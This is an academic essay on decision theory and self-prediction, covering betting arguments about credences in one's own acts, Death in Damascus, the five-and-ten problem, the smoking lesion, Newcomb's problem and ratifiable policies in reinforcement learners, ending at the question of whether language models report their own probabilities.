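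The main argument starts from a common way of measuring belief. Suppose a ticket pays $200 if it rains, and you would be equally willing to buy or sell it for $90. Your credence in rain is then 90/200, or 0.45. Only the ratio matters, so you should feel the same about a $9 ticket that pays $20.

Now suppose the ticket pays out if you yourself do A. Without a bet you would prefer B, and you would need to gain more than $4 to prefer A. A ticket that costs $10 and pays $15 gives you a net gain of $5 if you do A, so you should buy it and do A. A ticket that costs $4 and pays $6 gives you only $2, so you should refuse it and do B. The ratio of price to prize is two-thirds in both cases, but you accept only the first ticket because each ticket is in effect a bonus for doing A, and only the first bonus is large enough. Spohn concluded that bets on your own acts don't reveal a credence.

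Rabinowicz points out that this argument assumes you are certain you would do A after buying the ticket. He offers a version that requires only a high probability that you would. Offering a good enough bet makes A more likely, so trying to measure the probability changes it. But this version also covers acts you aren't yet deliberating about, since a large bet on what you'll have for dinner next Tuesday could change what you eat. It would therefore rule out predictions that Levi allows.

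In his own argument, Levi treats the bet and the act as a single decision. Suppose A is worth 10 to the agent and B is worth 6, and a bet on A costs 4 and pays 5. The agent has four options: A or B, each with or without the bet.

| | Take the bet on A | Refuse the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Do A | 11 | 10 |
| Do B | 2 | 6 |

The agent does best by taking the bet and doing A. Even at a price of 5, it would lose nothing, because it can do A and get its money back. It should therefore pay up to the full prize, which makes its betting rate 1. If betting rates are credences, the agent is certain that it will do A.

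Levi also held that an act isn't a real option for an agent that is certain it won't perform it. The agent could then never regard a worse act, such as B, as available, so rules of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. Levi avoided this result by giving up the agent's probabilities for its own options. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), he says that such credences need not be contradictory, but calls them a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation because the agent can't use them to calculate expected values.

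### What survives of the argument

Rabinowicz objects that an agent may be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them alone. A driver stuck behind a slow lorry may be happy to change lanes and accelerate, but won't accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Likewise, an agent that doubts it will do A has reason to refuse an expensive bet on A. Levi replies that the agent controls the whole combination, so such doubt doesn't arise. This reply defends his calculation but weakens his conclusion, because a price based on what the agent can bring about doesn't measure what it expects.

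Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, gives an everyday example of the same problem. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If someone offered him a million dollars to do so, he would lie awake worrying, and his confidence would drop. Nobody would conclude that he had no credence before the offer. Eriksson and Rabinowicz, in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, treat this as a general objection to defining credences by bets. James Joyce, who defends credences about one's own acts, says the betting argument shows "only that they are difficult to measure" (quoted in Liu and Price, 2019, *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*).

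Rabinowicz describes a bet that could measure an agent's probabilities for its own choices. The agent agrees to trade a ticket that pays $10 if it does A, at a stated price, without knowing whether it will have to buy or sell. If its credence in A is 0.6, a fair price is $6. At $5 it would expect to lose $1 if it had to sell, and at $7 it would expect to lose $1 if it had to buy. The agreement gives the agent no extra reason to do or avoid A as long as it has no idea which side it will get. Rabinowicz concedes that such complete uncertainty is rare, and his calculation also assumes that the agent judges the agreement by its worst case.

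A readout of a system's probabilities makes bets unnecessary. Hájek considers an agent that learns, while deliberating, the chance that it will choose a certain option. It is widely accepted that an agent that knows the chance of an event, and nothing more informative, should match its credence to that chance. Under the strong thesis, the agent should have no credence about its choice, even though it has learned the chance.

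Hájek also questions Levi's assumption that the agent must be certain of the outcome. Computing an answer can take time, so even an agent that is sure it will choose rationally may not yet have worked out which option is rational. Until it does, it can reasonably be uncertain about what it will do.

Spohn had a simpler argument that doesn't involve betting. A decision maker picks the act with the best expected results, however likely that act was, so the act's probability doesn't affect the choice. Rabinowicz replies that the probability could still save effort, because an agent need not spend long considering an unattractive option that it is unlikely to choose.

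Credences about one's own acts are also hard to separate from other credences. Suppose you think a friend will come to a party with a probability of 0.9 if you go and 0.1 if you don't, and 0.6 overall. Then your probability of going must be

(0.6 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.625

If you are not allowed a credence of 0.625 about yourself, you must give up at least one of your credences about your friend. Defenders of the strong thesis can accept this, but then deliberating about one choice leaves gaps in many other beliefs.

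Liu and Price think much of the dispute is about words. In Frank Ramsey's theory, an agent's choices among bets define its credences. Liu and Price compare these choices to a bank of switches that the agent is free to set. The settings reveal what the agent believes about other things, but no further bet reveals a belief about a switch it is now setting. Joyce's theory does include beliefs about the choice being made. He treats an intention as partly a belief about what one will do, and says this belief is self-fulfilling because becoming more confident that you will decide on A is itself evidence that you will. Ramsey would call the same state an intention, not a belief.

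Even so, the two sides agree that there are limits on how an agent may use predictions about its own choice. Joyce rejects reasoning of the form "I will probably do A, so I should do A". He also holds that a deliberating agent may ignore earlier evidence about what it is likely to do, because the decision is still up to the agent. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) likewise rejects a blanket ban on self-prediction but limits its use. It argues that what you ought to do if you were fully rational and strong-willed still carries some weight when you expect to fall short. *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) argues that Hájek never considers the most plausible version of the thesis he attacks.

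The strong thesis therefore doesn't seem to hold for every possible agent. It is still true that ordinary bets can't measure these credences, and that the probability of an act is not in itself a reason to perform it. But that probability can matter indirectly, when it is evidence about the agent's situation.

### Death in Damascus

A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow, in either Damascus or Aleppo. Death has already predicted where the man will be and will wait for him there. The man knows that Death's predictions are always right. Should he stay or go to Aleppo?

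If he is inclined to stay, Death is probably in Damascus, so Aleppo looks safer. But once he leans towards Aleppo, Death is probably there, and Damascus looks safer. Brian Skyrms modelled this kind of deliberation in 1990 as a process in which the agent's current probability of acting feeds into the next round. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives one possible rule:

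new P(A) = P(A) × U(A) / U(status quo)

Here U(A) is the current expected value of act A, and U(status quo) is the average value of all the acts, weighted by their current probabilities. Acts that are better than average become more likely, and worse ones become less likely. The rule requires positive values.

Suppose survival is worth 1 and death 0, and the man starts with a 0.6 probability of staying. He then thinks Death is in Damascus with probability 0.6. Staying is worth 0.4 and leaving is worth 0.6, so the weighted average is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. The new probability of staying is 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.48 = 0.5. Death is now equally likely to be in either city, so both acts have the same value and the probability stops changing.

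The probability jumps to 0.5 in a single step because of the numbers chosen. If death is worth 1 and survival 2, the same rule takes several rounds.

| Round | Probability of staying | Value of staying | Value of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 1.400 | 1.600 |
| 1 | 0.568 | 1.432 | 1.568 |
| 2 | 0.545 | 1.455 | 1.545 |
| 3 | 0.530 | 1.470 | 1.530 |
| 4 | 0.520 | 1.480 | 1.520 |

Adding the same amount to every outcome normally makes no difference in decision theory. Here it changes the speed of deliberation but not where it ends, so the speed comes from the rule rather than from the man's problem.

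These calculations follow causal decision theory, which values an act by its likely effects and ignores what the act merely indicates. The man can't move Death by changing his mind, so he values both acts using his current belief about where Death is. At the start, leaving for Aleppo is worth more, but Joyce argues that an agent should act on its valuations only after they reflect all its available evidence about what its acts would cause. The man's preference for Aleppo is evidence about where Death is, so he has to take it into account before he acts.

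When he gives each act a probability of 0.5, he may choose either. Both seem to offer an even chance of survival, yet he knows he will meet Death whichever he picks. In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce (2012) accepts that a rational agent may choose an act it knows it will regret. One could also question whether such a perfect predictor is possible. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim that nobody can always predict a free agent, even with full information about it and even if it doesn't choose at random.

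The final probabilities need not be equal. Suppose staying is worth an extra 0.2 because it saves the man a journey, with survival again worth 1 and death 0. If p is the probability of staying, the two acts are equally good when 1 − p + 0.2 = p, which gives p = 0.6. He ends up more likely to stay, although he doesn't think staying is better. Joyce interprets such a probability as the strength of the agent's motives once the agent has taken everything into account. A readout of 0.6 for an action therefore doesn't show that the system thinks that action is better.

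### The trouble with certainty

Under the rule in the Damascus example, an act with a probability of zero can never recover, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Certainty causes a different problem for evidential decision theory, which prefers the act that would be the best news. To value an act, an agent needs the probability of each outcome given that act:

P(outcome | act) = P(outcome and act) / P(act)

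If the agent is certain that it won't perform the act, both numbers on the right are zero, and the division is undefined. Hájek would avoid the division by treating conditional probabilities as basic. The agent can then have an opinion about the act it won't perform, but something other than the division has to make that opinion reasonable.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how badly this can go with the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The agent is a program that can reason about its own code. It looks for a proof that "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

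This can fail even though the $10 is worth more. Suppose there is a proof of the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". Given enough time, the agent will find the proof and take the $5. The first half of the statement is then true. The second half is also true, because in standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10.

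So if the statement has a proof, it is true, and the agent can prove this implication. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. The proof therefore exists, and an agent that searches long enough finds it and takes the $5 without making a logical error. The agent never tests its belief that the $10 is worthless, because that belief stops it from taking the $10.

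Demski and Garrabrant admit that they rigged the example slightly by having the agent take the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 by default. An agent that acts on any proof about the outcomes of its actions may take either bill, depending on the order in which it searches for proofs.

One remedy is to make the agent try every action occasionally. Suppose it ignores its own judgment in 2% of cases and picks one of the two bills at random. Each bill then has a probability of at least 0.01, so the division is never by zero, and the agent will eventually take the $10 and see that it gets $10. The randomness has to be unpredictable to the agent. If the agent could work out in advance that it won't pick at random this time, it would again be certain of its choice.

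A softmax policy explores in this way automatically, since it gives every action some probability as long as the logits are finite and the temperature is above zero. Greedy decoding and discarding unlikely tokens before sampling both remove this protection.

Because it explores, the agent still takes the $5 in 1% of cases after it knows that the $10 is better, losing an average of five cents per choice. That loss hardly matters, but a 1% chance of driving off a cliff would be unacceptable.

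Exploration can also mislead an agent when others react to its policy. Suppose a trading partner can see the agent's action probabilities and pays the agent $5 each round if its probability of keeping agreements is at least 90%. Keeping an agreement costs the agent $1. An agent that usually breaks agreements and keeps 1% of them by random exploration never receives the $5. It learns that keeping an agreement loses $1, although always keeping them would earn $4 a round. Its random trials don't test that policy, because its probability of keeping agreements is still 1% in the rounds when it happens to keep one.

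### Agents that predict themselves

Some theorists have built self-prediction into their formal models of agents. They usually start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that can learn in any computable environment. AIXI considers every such environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. No real computer could run it. It also treats itself as separate from its environment, so it does not predict its own actions as part of the world.

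Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) proposes a "self-modeling" framework for agents that are part of the world and have limited computing power. One purpose is to let an agent work out the value of extra computing resources, which is difficult if its model of the world leaves out its own computation. Another is to help it prevent other agents from predicting it. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds predictions of the agent's own actions to AIXI, but still keeps the agent separate from its environment.

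Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) remove that separation in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agents have beliefs about whole "universes", each of which includes the agent and its surroundings. An agent therefore predicts its own next action, which the strong thesis rules out. It also predicts its next observation, and updates its beliefs about both as events unfold.

Self-prediction matters when an agent meets others like itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player that treats the other's choice as independent of its own does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

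Let q be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as the agent, whichever that is. Cooperating has an expected value of 3q. Defecting has an expected value of q + 5(1 − q), or 5 − 4q. Cooperating is better when q is above 5/7, or about 0.71. Against an exact copy, q is 1, so the agent compares 3 for cooperating with 1 for defecting.

Meulemans and colleagues' agents reason in this evidential way. Their beliefs link their own actions to those of others, so an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will do. A causal decision theorist would object that the choice doesn't affect the other player, and that defecting still scores higher whatever the other player does. Self-prediction provides this evidence, but it doesn't settle whether the agent should act on it. The agent can also be wrong about the similarity. If it cooperates with a player that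 defects regardless, it gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have got by defecting.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents' predictions converge to the true probabilities, even while other agents are still learning, if the actual universe is among the ones the agents consider. This condition is called a "grain of truth". They also prove that such agents come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about itself and its similarity to others. This equilibrium doesn't guarantee cooperation. As in the five-and-ten problem, a mistaken belief about an action can keep an agent from taking it, so the agent may never test that belief.

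The grain-of-truth condition is hard to meet, because each agent must consider universes containing other agents that are predicting it. Meulemans and colleagues meet it for idealised agents that consider all computable universes and favour simple ones. They use reflective oracles, the hypothetical devices that avoid the liar paradox by sometimes answering at random.

They also prove that these idealised agents always start out expecting some connection between their own policy and their environment. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so it gets more weight. But the result guarantees only that the connection is greater than zero, and an agent facing the payoffs above would cooperate only if q were above 0.71.

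## Do its own probabilities tell a system what its choice is evidence of?

An agent treats its own act as evidence when it cooperates because its choice suggests that a similar agent is cooperating too. In some situations this looks like a mistake, and the standard example is the smoking lesion. In this imaginary case, smoking is harmless, but some people have a lesion that tends to cause both smoking and cancer, so smokers get cancer more often than other people. Should someone who would enjoy smoking abstain?

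Evidential and causal decision theory disagree because they use different probabilities. Let s be a state of the world that the act can't influence, such as having the lesion, and let u(s, a) be the value of doing a in that state. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, uses rules of this form:

evidential value of a = Σ_s P(s | a) × u(s, a)

causal value of a = Σ_s P(s) × u(s, a)

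An evidential decision maker abstains because she would probably have the lesion given that she smokes. A causal decision maker uses the same probability of a lesion for both acts, so she smokes for the pleasure. The causal answer looks right in this case, because abstaining gives up the pleasure without removing the lesion.

### Cravings as evidence

Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey argued that evidential decision theory also recommends smoking, provided the agent knows its own beliefs and desires. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence. A "tickle" is any reliable inner sign of the hidden cause.

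Suppose the lesion makes people smoke only by giving them a craving. Half the population has the lesion. The craving affects 80% of people with the lesion and 20% of the rest. 90% of people with the craving smoke, as do 10% of people without it, whether or not they have the lesion. The table gives the share of each group that has the lesion.

| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 74% | 26% |
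| People with the craving | 80% | 80% |
| People without the craving | 20% | 20% |

In the whole population, smoking is strong evidence of a lesion. But someone who has noticed her craving already knows that her chance of a lesion is 80%, and it stays at 80% whether she smokes or not. In other words, the craving screens off smoking from the lesion. Both theories then use the same 80% chance of a lesion for either act, and so recommend smoking.

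A hidden cause need not produce a craving that anyone can feel. Eells argued that a rational agent always has knowledge of its own beliefs and desires to use instead, which he called a metatickle. If a lesion makes a rational person smoke, it must do so by giving her beliefs and desires that make smoking look best. Once she knows what those are, smoking gives her no further evidence about whether she has the lesion. Jeffrey made a similar argument about the beliefs and desires an agent has at the end of deliberation. Huttegger finds the idea appealing but complains that neither Eells nor Jeffrey explained how deliberation produces this knowledge.

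A system that chooses by chance can have a much simpler tickle, namely its own action probability. Suppose the system draws its action using a random number that has nothing to do with the lesion. If its probability of smoking is 0.3, then it smokes 30% of the time with or without a lesion:

P(smoke | π = 0.3, lesion) = P(smoke | π = 0.3, no lesion) = 0.3

By Bayes' rule, smoking then leaves the probability of a lesion the same as it was after the system read the 0.3. An exact readout of the action probability therefore screens off the act from any cause that works through that probability. This argument doesn't need Eells's assumption that the cause works through rational beliefs and desires. The result would be the same whether the lesion distorted the system's reasoning or altered a single weight in its network.

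The smoking lesion is a poor test of these ideas. *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Demski's forum post about robots with separate epistemic and decision modules, calls the problem ill-posed. In the story, people with the lesion are more likely to smoke, but if they followed evidential decision theory and knew the story, they wouldn't be inclined to smoke. A comment in *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* points out that versions of the problem also differ on whether people can check if they enjoy smoking.

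### Robots that don't know what they like

Demski's example of the smoking robots is meant to repair the problem. A factory makes equal numbers of robots that love smoking and robots that don't. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every robot on it, whether or not that robot smokes. The robots know all this but can't see the list. Each robot values the outcomes as follows.

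| | Destroyed | Not destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | 10 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Other robot abstains | −100 | 0 |

Since its epistemic module has no access to its preferences, a robot can learn its type only from what it does.

Suppose, for illustration, that smoke-lovers smoke 30% of the time and other robots 1% of the time, through random exploration. Then

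P(lover | smokes) = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.01) ≈ 0.97

P(lover | abstains) = 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.99) ≈ 0.41

An evidential smoke-lover expects about 10 − 97 = −87 from smoking and −41 from abstaining, so it abstains. A causal smoke-lover uses a probability of 0.5 for both acts, expects −40 from smoking and −50 from abstaining, and smokes. The causal robot does better because the hunter destroys it whether or not it smokes, and smoking gains it 10.

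The 30% figure can't last in a population of evidential robots, because the lovers would cut back. They wouldn't stop completely, because if they smoked no more often than the others, smoking would not be evidence of a robot's type and lovers would have no reason to abstain. Demski concludes that they end up smoking slightly more often than the exploration rate. A commenter calculated that with equal numbers of each type, lovers would smoke about 1.5 times as often as the others, or roughly 1.5% of the time here. If lovers made up 95% of the population, they would smoke about 53% of the time, because even a robot that abstained would expect to be a lover.

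Demski's post excludes every kind of introspection, so its robots can't read their own probabilities. If the epistemic module did receive the robot's probability of smoking, a reading of 0.30 could come only from a smoke-lover. A robot with that reading would know that the hunter will destroy it, and smoking would give it no further evidence. It would expect −90 from smoking and −100 from abstaining, so the evidential robot would smoke, as causal decision theory recommends.

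After seeing 0.30, the robot smokes whenever it isn't exploring, so 0.30 was its inclination before it saw the number. To report the current choice, the display would have to show the final probability, 0.99. A reading of 0.99 also identifies the robot as a lover, and a lover that sees 0.99 smokes 99% of the time, so the display would be accurate.

An exact readout would also end the arrangement in which lovers smoke 1.5% of the time. A reading of 0.015 rather than 0.010 would reveal the robot's type, and the lover would start smoking. A record of past behaviour would distinguish the types far less reliably. In 2,000 choices, a lover would smoke about 30 times and another robot about 20 times, but each count would typically be off by about 5.

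### When the readout doesn't help

The screening-off argument requires an exact reading of the probability behind the action. If the display rounds to the nearest tenth, 0.015 and 0.010 both appear as 0. The robot then can't tell its type from the reading, so smoking is again evidence of being a lover, and the lovers keep abstaining almost all the time.

An unknown scale can cause the same problem. Suppose lovers smoke with probability 0.30 and others with probability 0.01, and the display is equally likely to show the true probability or one-thirtieth of it. A reading of 0.01 could then come from another robot with an accurate display or from a lover with a scaled one. These are equally likely, so the robot still has an even chance of being a lover. If it smokes, that chance rises to 0.97, and if it abstains, it falls to 0.41, just as it did without a readout. If the display might instead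 halve the number, the reading would still show whether the robot is a lover, because a lover's reading would be 0.30 or 0.15, and another robot's would be 0.01 or 0.005.

The readout also fails if the cause acts after the system has computed its probabilities. Suppose both types read a 0.10 probability of smoking, but a wiring fault found only in lovers makes them smoke in 20% of the cases where they chose to abstain. Lovers then smoke 28% of the time and others 10%, so smoking raises the chance of being a lover to 0.74 and abstaining lowers it to 0.44. An evidential lover would expect about −64 from smoking and −44 from abstaining, and would try to abstain. The screening-off argument fails here because it depends on the assumption that, once the probability is fixed, only chance affects whether the system smokes.

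A comment in *The Smoking Lesion* describes a human version of the problem. Suppose the lesion gives people a desire strong enough to make them smoke, and people without it have only weaker desires. Someone may feel a desire to smoke but be unable to tell whether it is that strong. She finds out only by smoking or not smoking, so her act still gives her evidence about the lesion that introspection didn't.

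A commenter on Demski's post objects that the robots' calculation is inconsistent. When a smoke-lover considers the possibility that it isn't one, it still values smoking at +10, though a robot of the other type would value it at −1. It is treating its type as uncertain when it assigns probabilities but as known when it assigns values. The commenter would instead weight each type's own values by the probability of being that type. Both types would then make the same calculation and the same choice, so smoking would no longer be evidence of anything. With an even chance of being a lover, every robot would smoke, because smoking is worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and abstaining is worth −50.

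This correction removes the conflict between the two theories, but the robots still don't know their own preferences, and those that dislike smoking now lose 1 each time they smoke. A readout of action probabilities can't help them because it would be 0.99 for both types of robot, so they would need a readout of their preferences.

The same commenter also builds a case against causal decision theory. In this case, the robots no longer care about being destroyed. Smoking is worth 10 to a lover if the hunter then destroys it, but −90 if it survives, because it falls ill afterwards. Smoking is worth −100 to robots of the other type, and abstaining is worth 0 to every robot. A lover that follows evidential decision theory reasons that if it smokes, it must be a lover, so the hunter will destroy it and smoking is worth 10. It smokes, and it is right. A lover that follows causal decision theory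 gives itself an even chance of survival, values smoking at −40, and abstains.

Another commenter replies that abstaining is the sensible choice for a robot that knows so little. A person in that position might do better by noticing a warm feeling at the thought of the act, but the robots don't have that extra information.

The warm feeling works like a readout of how much the agent values the act. A readout of action probabilities wouldn't help the causal robots here, since both types would abstain except when exploring, and the readout would show 0.01 for the act in both. Their decision modules calculate different values, −40 for lovers and −100 for the others, but choosing the best action and exploring at a fixed rate discards that difference. A softmax policy would preserve some of it, because its probabilities depend on how far apart the values are.

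These cases support Demski's suggestion in the post. If an agent could take account of every input to its decision, the two theories would agree. When it can't, causal decision theory makes up for the missing knowledge by ignoring connections that the knowledge would have screened off. Demski offers this as a plausible intuition, without proof, and admits that he has no example with a sensibly designed agent.

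A commenter proposed an example. An agent can attempt a mission that is worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails, with an even chance of each. First, it can pay 10 to run a computation that will change its estimate of success to either 1% or 99%. Running the computation is worth 34.5 on average, and attempting the mission without it is worth −450. The commenter argued that an evidential agent couldn't settle on always running the computation. If it did, it would attempt the mission only after a favourable result, so attempting it without the computation would seem to be evidence of a 99% chance of success. The commenter expected such an agent to usually run the computation but sometimes attempt the mission without it. Demski replied that the agent knows it hasn't run the computation and that, given this knowledge, attempting the mission isn't evidence of a 99% chance. The commenter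 then withdrew the example.

### Knowing one's own policy

In Newcomb's problem, the same kind of self-knowledge can cost an agent money. The agent may take an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A good predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box. Otherwise, it left the opaque box empty.

Suppose the opaque box is full with probability 0.9 if the agent takes one box and 0.1 if it takes both. Evidential decision theory values taking one box at $900,000 and taking both at $101,000, so it recommends taking one. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the contents are already fixed and the second box adds $1,000 either way.

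Suppose the predictor can read the agent's policy but can't foresee its random draws, and fills the opaque box with a probability equal to the agent's probability of taking one box. An agent whose readout shows 0.9 for one box knows that the opaque box is full with probability 0.9, whichever action it draws. Taking both is worth $1,000 more, so even an evidential agent prefers both. But once it acts on that preference, its probability of taking one box drops to the exploration rate, and the opaque box is almost always empty. Knowing its own probabilities therefore costs this agent nearly a million dollars, though the same knowledge lets the smoke-lover enjoy a cigarette.

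Jeffrey proposed a condition on rational choice that gives the same verdicts. An act is ratifiable if the agent would still prefer it after learning that it had decided on it. In the robot example, smoking is ratifiable for a smoke-lover because, even after deciding to smoke and so having good evidence that the hunter will destroy it, smoking is still worth 10 more to it than abstaining. Abstaining isn't ratifiable, because a smoke-lover that has decided to abstain would also gain 10 by smoking. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that has decided on one box expects the box to be full and would gain $1,000 by switching to both, so only taking both is ratifiable.

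Eells and Jeffrey expected ordinary deliberation to reach the same result without a readout, but Brian Skyrms found a gap in their reasoning, which Huttegger sets out. Let p be the agent's current probability of taking both boxes, and suppose p moves towards whichever option currently has the higher evidential value. As the agent becomes surer of its choice, p approaches 0 or 1 and the choice becomes weaker evidence about the opaque box. The difference between the probability that the box is full if the agent takes one box and the probability that it is full if the agent takes both therefore shrinks towards zero. Taking one box has the higher evidential value as long as this difference is above 0.001, because 0.001 × $1,000,000 equals the $1,000 in the other box.

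Suppose the difference is 3.2p(1 − p), which is 0.8 at p = 0.5. An agent that starts undecided leans towards one box, so p falls until the difference reaches 0.001, at a p of about 0.0003. The agent ends up almost certain to take one box, contrary to the tickle defence.

An exact readout gives a different result because it removes the difference at every value of p when the predictor knows only the policy. Huttegger shows that other plausible models of deliberation do lead to the causal answer. He calls his proposal modest and says the theories still disagree in some cases where an agent doesn't expect to be fully effective.

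Demski has argued more generally that an evidential agent will usually act as causal theory advises if it knows its own policy and explores a little, giving every action a nonzero probability. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. Two copies of an agent both know that they cooperate with probability 0.99, but they use separate random numbers. For either copy, cooperating is worth 0.99 × 3 = 2.97, and defecting is worth 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.96. Each copy already knows how likely the other is to cooperate, so its own draw adds no evidence about the other's choice, and it prefers to defect.

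The argument fails if the copies share their random numbers. They then always act alike, so an evidential agent again prefers to cooperate, even if it knows its policy exactly. The argument also fails in Newcomb's problem if the predictor foresees the random draw as well as the policy. A reading of 0.9 then no longer screens off the act from the contents of the box, so an evidential agent takes one box while a causal agent takes both.

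Such a predictor is conceivable for a language model because the decoder's random numbers come from a deterministic program. Under controlled conditions, someone with the model's weights, the text so far and the program's starting value could compute the next token in advance. Demski concedes that his argument still needs a proper formal statement.

A causal agent may have another reason to take one box. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider an agent that might itself be a simulation run by the predictor. If it is the simulation, its choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. With an even chance of being the simulation, taking one box is worth $499,500 more than taking both (0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000). The agent couldn't work out which it was from a readout of its probabilities,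 because an exact simulation would have the same ones.

Cooper and colleagues extend this idea to predictors that respond to an agent's action probabilities in more complicated ways. They prove that causal reasoning, with suitable beliefs about being a simulation, can support the policy that would have been best to commit to in advance. The proof requires the predictor's response to change smoothly with the probabilities. If the response can jump, then in some problems no reasonable beliefs of this kind support that policy.

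### What a learner can settle on

A learning system can face Newcomb's problem without anyone programming a decision theory into it. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies environments where rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as its actions. For example, if a self-driving car alternates at random between careful and aggressive days, other drivers can't tell which it is, and careful driving may look best. Once many such cars are on the road and known to be careful, drivers start cutting them off.

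Bell and colleagues consider learners that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner's estimates become accurate and its policy converges, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it still takes is one of the best available, given how the environment responds to that policy.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, p is the probability of taking one box. One box pays 10p on average and both boxes pay 10p + 5, so taking both always pays 5 more. But the average reward of the whole policy is

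p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

which is highest when the agent always takes one box. A learner that keeps exploring can settle only on taking both, and earns 5 when it could have earned 10. If it stops exploring early, it may stay with one box, because it no longer tests the alternative.

Ratifiable policies can also be poor when a problem has several of them. Suppose a learner plays against an opponent that uses the same policy. Each gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. Always choosing A is ratifiable, but so is always choosing B, which earns half as much. Choosing A one-third of the time is also ratifiable, and earns only 2/3 on average.

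Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is an even split between the two cities. A learner that takes its best-looking action except when exploring can't produce an even split, so its policy never converges. A softmax learner can approach a split if its temperature falls slowly enough, and it reliably did so in experiments with an uneven version of the problem. Bell and colleagues also construct a three-action problem in which the softmax learner, too, almost surely never converges.

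They suggest having a learner estimate the value of whole policies. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that compares policies this way. In its version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The agent takes one box when the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55 and both when it is below, which is the best policy in each case. But the agent started with the full payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Its distinctive feature, planning for the worst case, also seems to play no part in this result, since the agent had no uncertainty about its environment.

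Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, explain why learners that act for themselves tend towards the causal answer. A link between an action and a reward can mislead if a hidden common cause influences both. They argue that an agent learning from its own actions avoids this problem because it observes the causes of those actions. They prove that once a learner accounts for all the direct causes of an action, the probability of a result given the action equals its probability if someone forces the action.

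Their example is an athlete who shoots only when he is healthy and close to the goal. He can score only if he is healthy and the goalkeeper is unfit, and the goalkeeper is unfit with probability 1/2. The athlete knows he is healthy, so he correctly expects to score half the time from close range. His coach can't observe his health and thinks he is healthy with probability 1/2. If she sees him shoot from close range, she can infer that he is healthy, so she also expects a goal with probability 1/2. But if she orders him to shoot, the shot is no longer evidence of his health, and the probability of a goal is 1/4. A coach who learned from match records that shots succeed half the time would overestimate the value of ordering one.

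Demski's robots are in the coach's position toward themselves, because their epistemic module can't observe their type, which causes both the smoking and the hunter's attack. Schulte and Poupart's assumption that an agent is "transparent to itself" is therefore a claim about how the agent is built. The assumption is reasonable for an ordinary reinforcement learner, whose policy chooses actions from the same observations that the learner records. A readout would make it true of the robots too, if the readout met the conditions for screening off.

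When an environment reacts to the policy, the policy is another hidden common cause, because it affects both the action and the reward. Suppose a learner in Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem makes 1,000 choices while its probability of taking one box is 0.9, and another 1,000 after that probability has fallen to 0.1. Its average rewards would be as follows.

| Probability of taking one box | Reward for one box | Reward for both boxes |
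|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 |
| All 2,000 choices together | 8.2 | 6.8 |

Taking both boxes pays 5 more at each probability, but taking one looks better when the learner combines all the results, because most of its one-box choices come from the period when the opaque box was usually full. A learner that recorded its action probability with each reward could separate the two periods and would correctly conclude that taking both pays more at any given policy. Without those probabilities, it would favour taking one box, which happens to be the more profitable policy.

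However, the second learner wouldn't keep that preference for long. Once it took one box 99% of the time, it would earn about 10 for each of those choices and about 15 whenever it explored by taking both. As those results accumulated, it would start taking both boxes again.

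## Do language models report the probabilities they actually assign?

Most people who use a language model can't see its probabilities, but they can ask it how sure it is. It often replies with a percentage, which may or may not match the probability the model assigns to its answer, and may or may not match how often such answers are correct.

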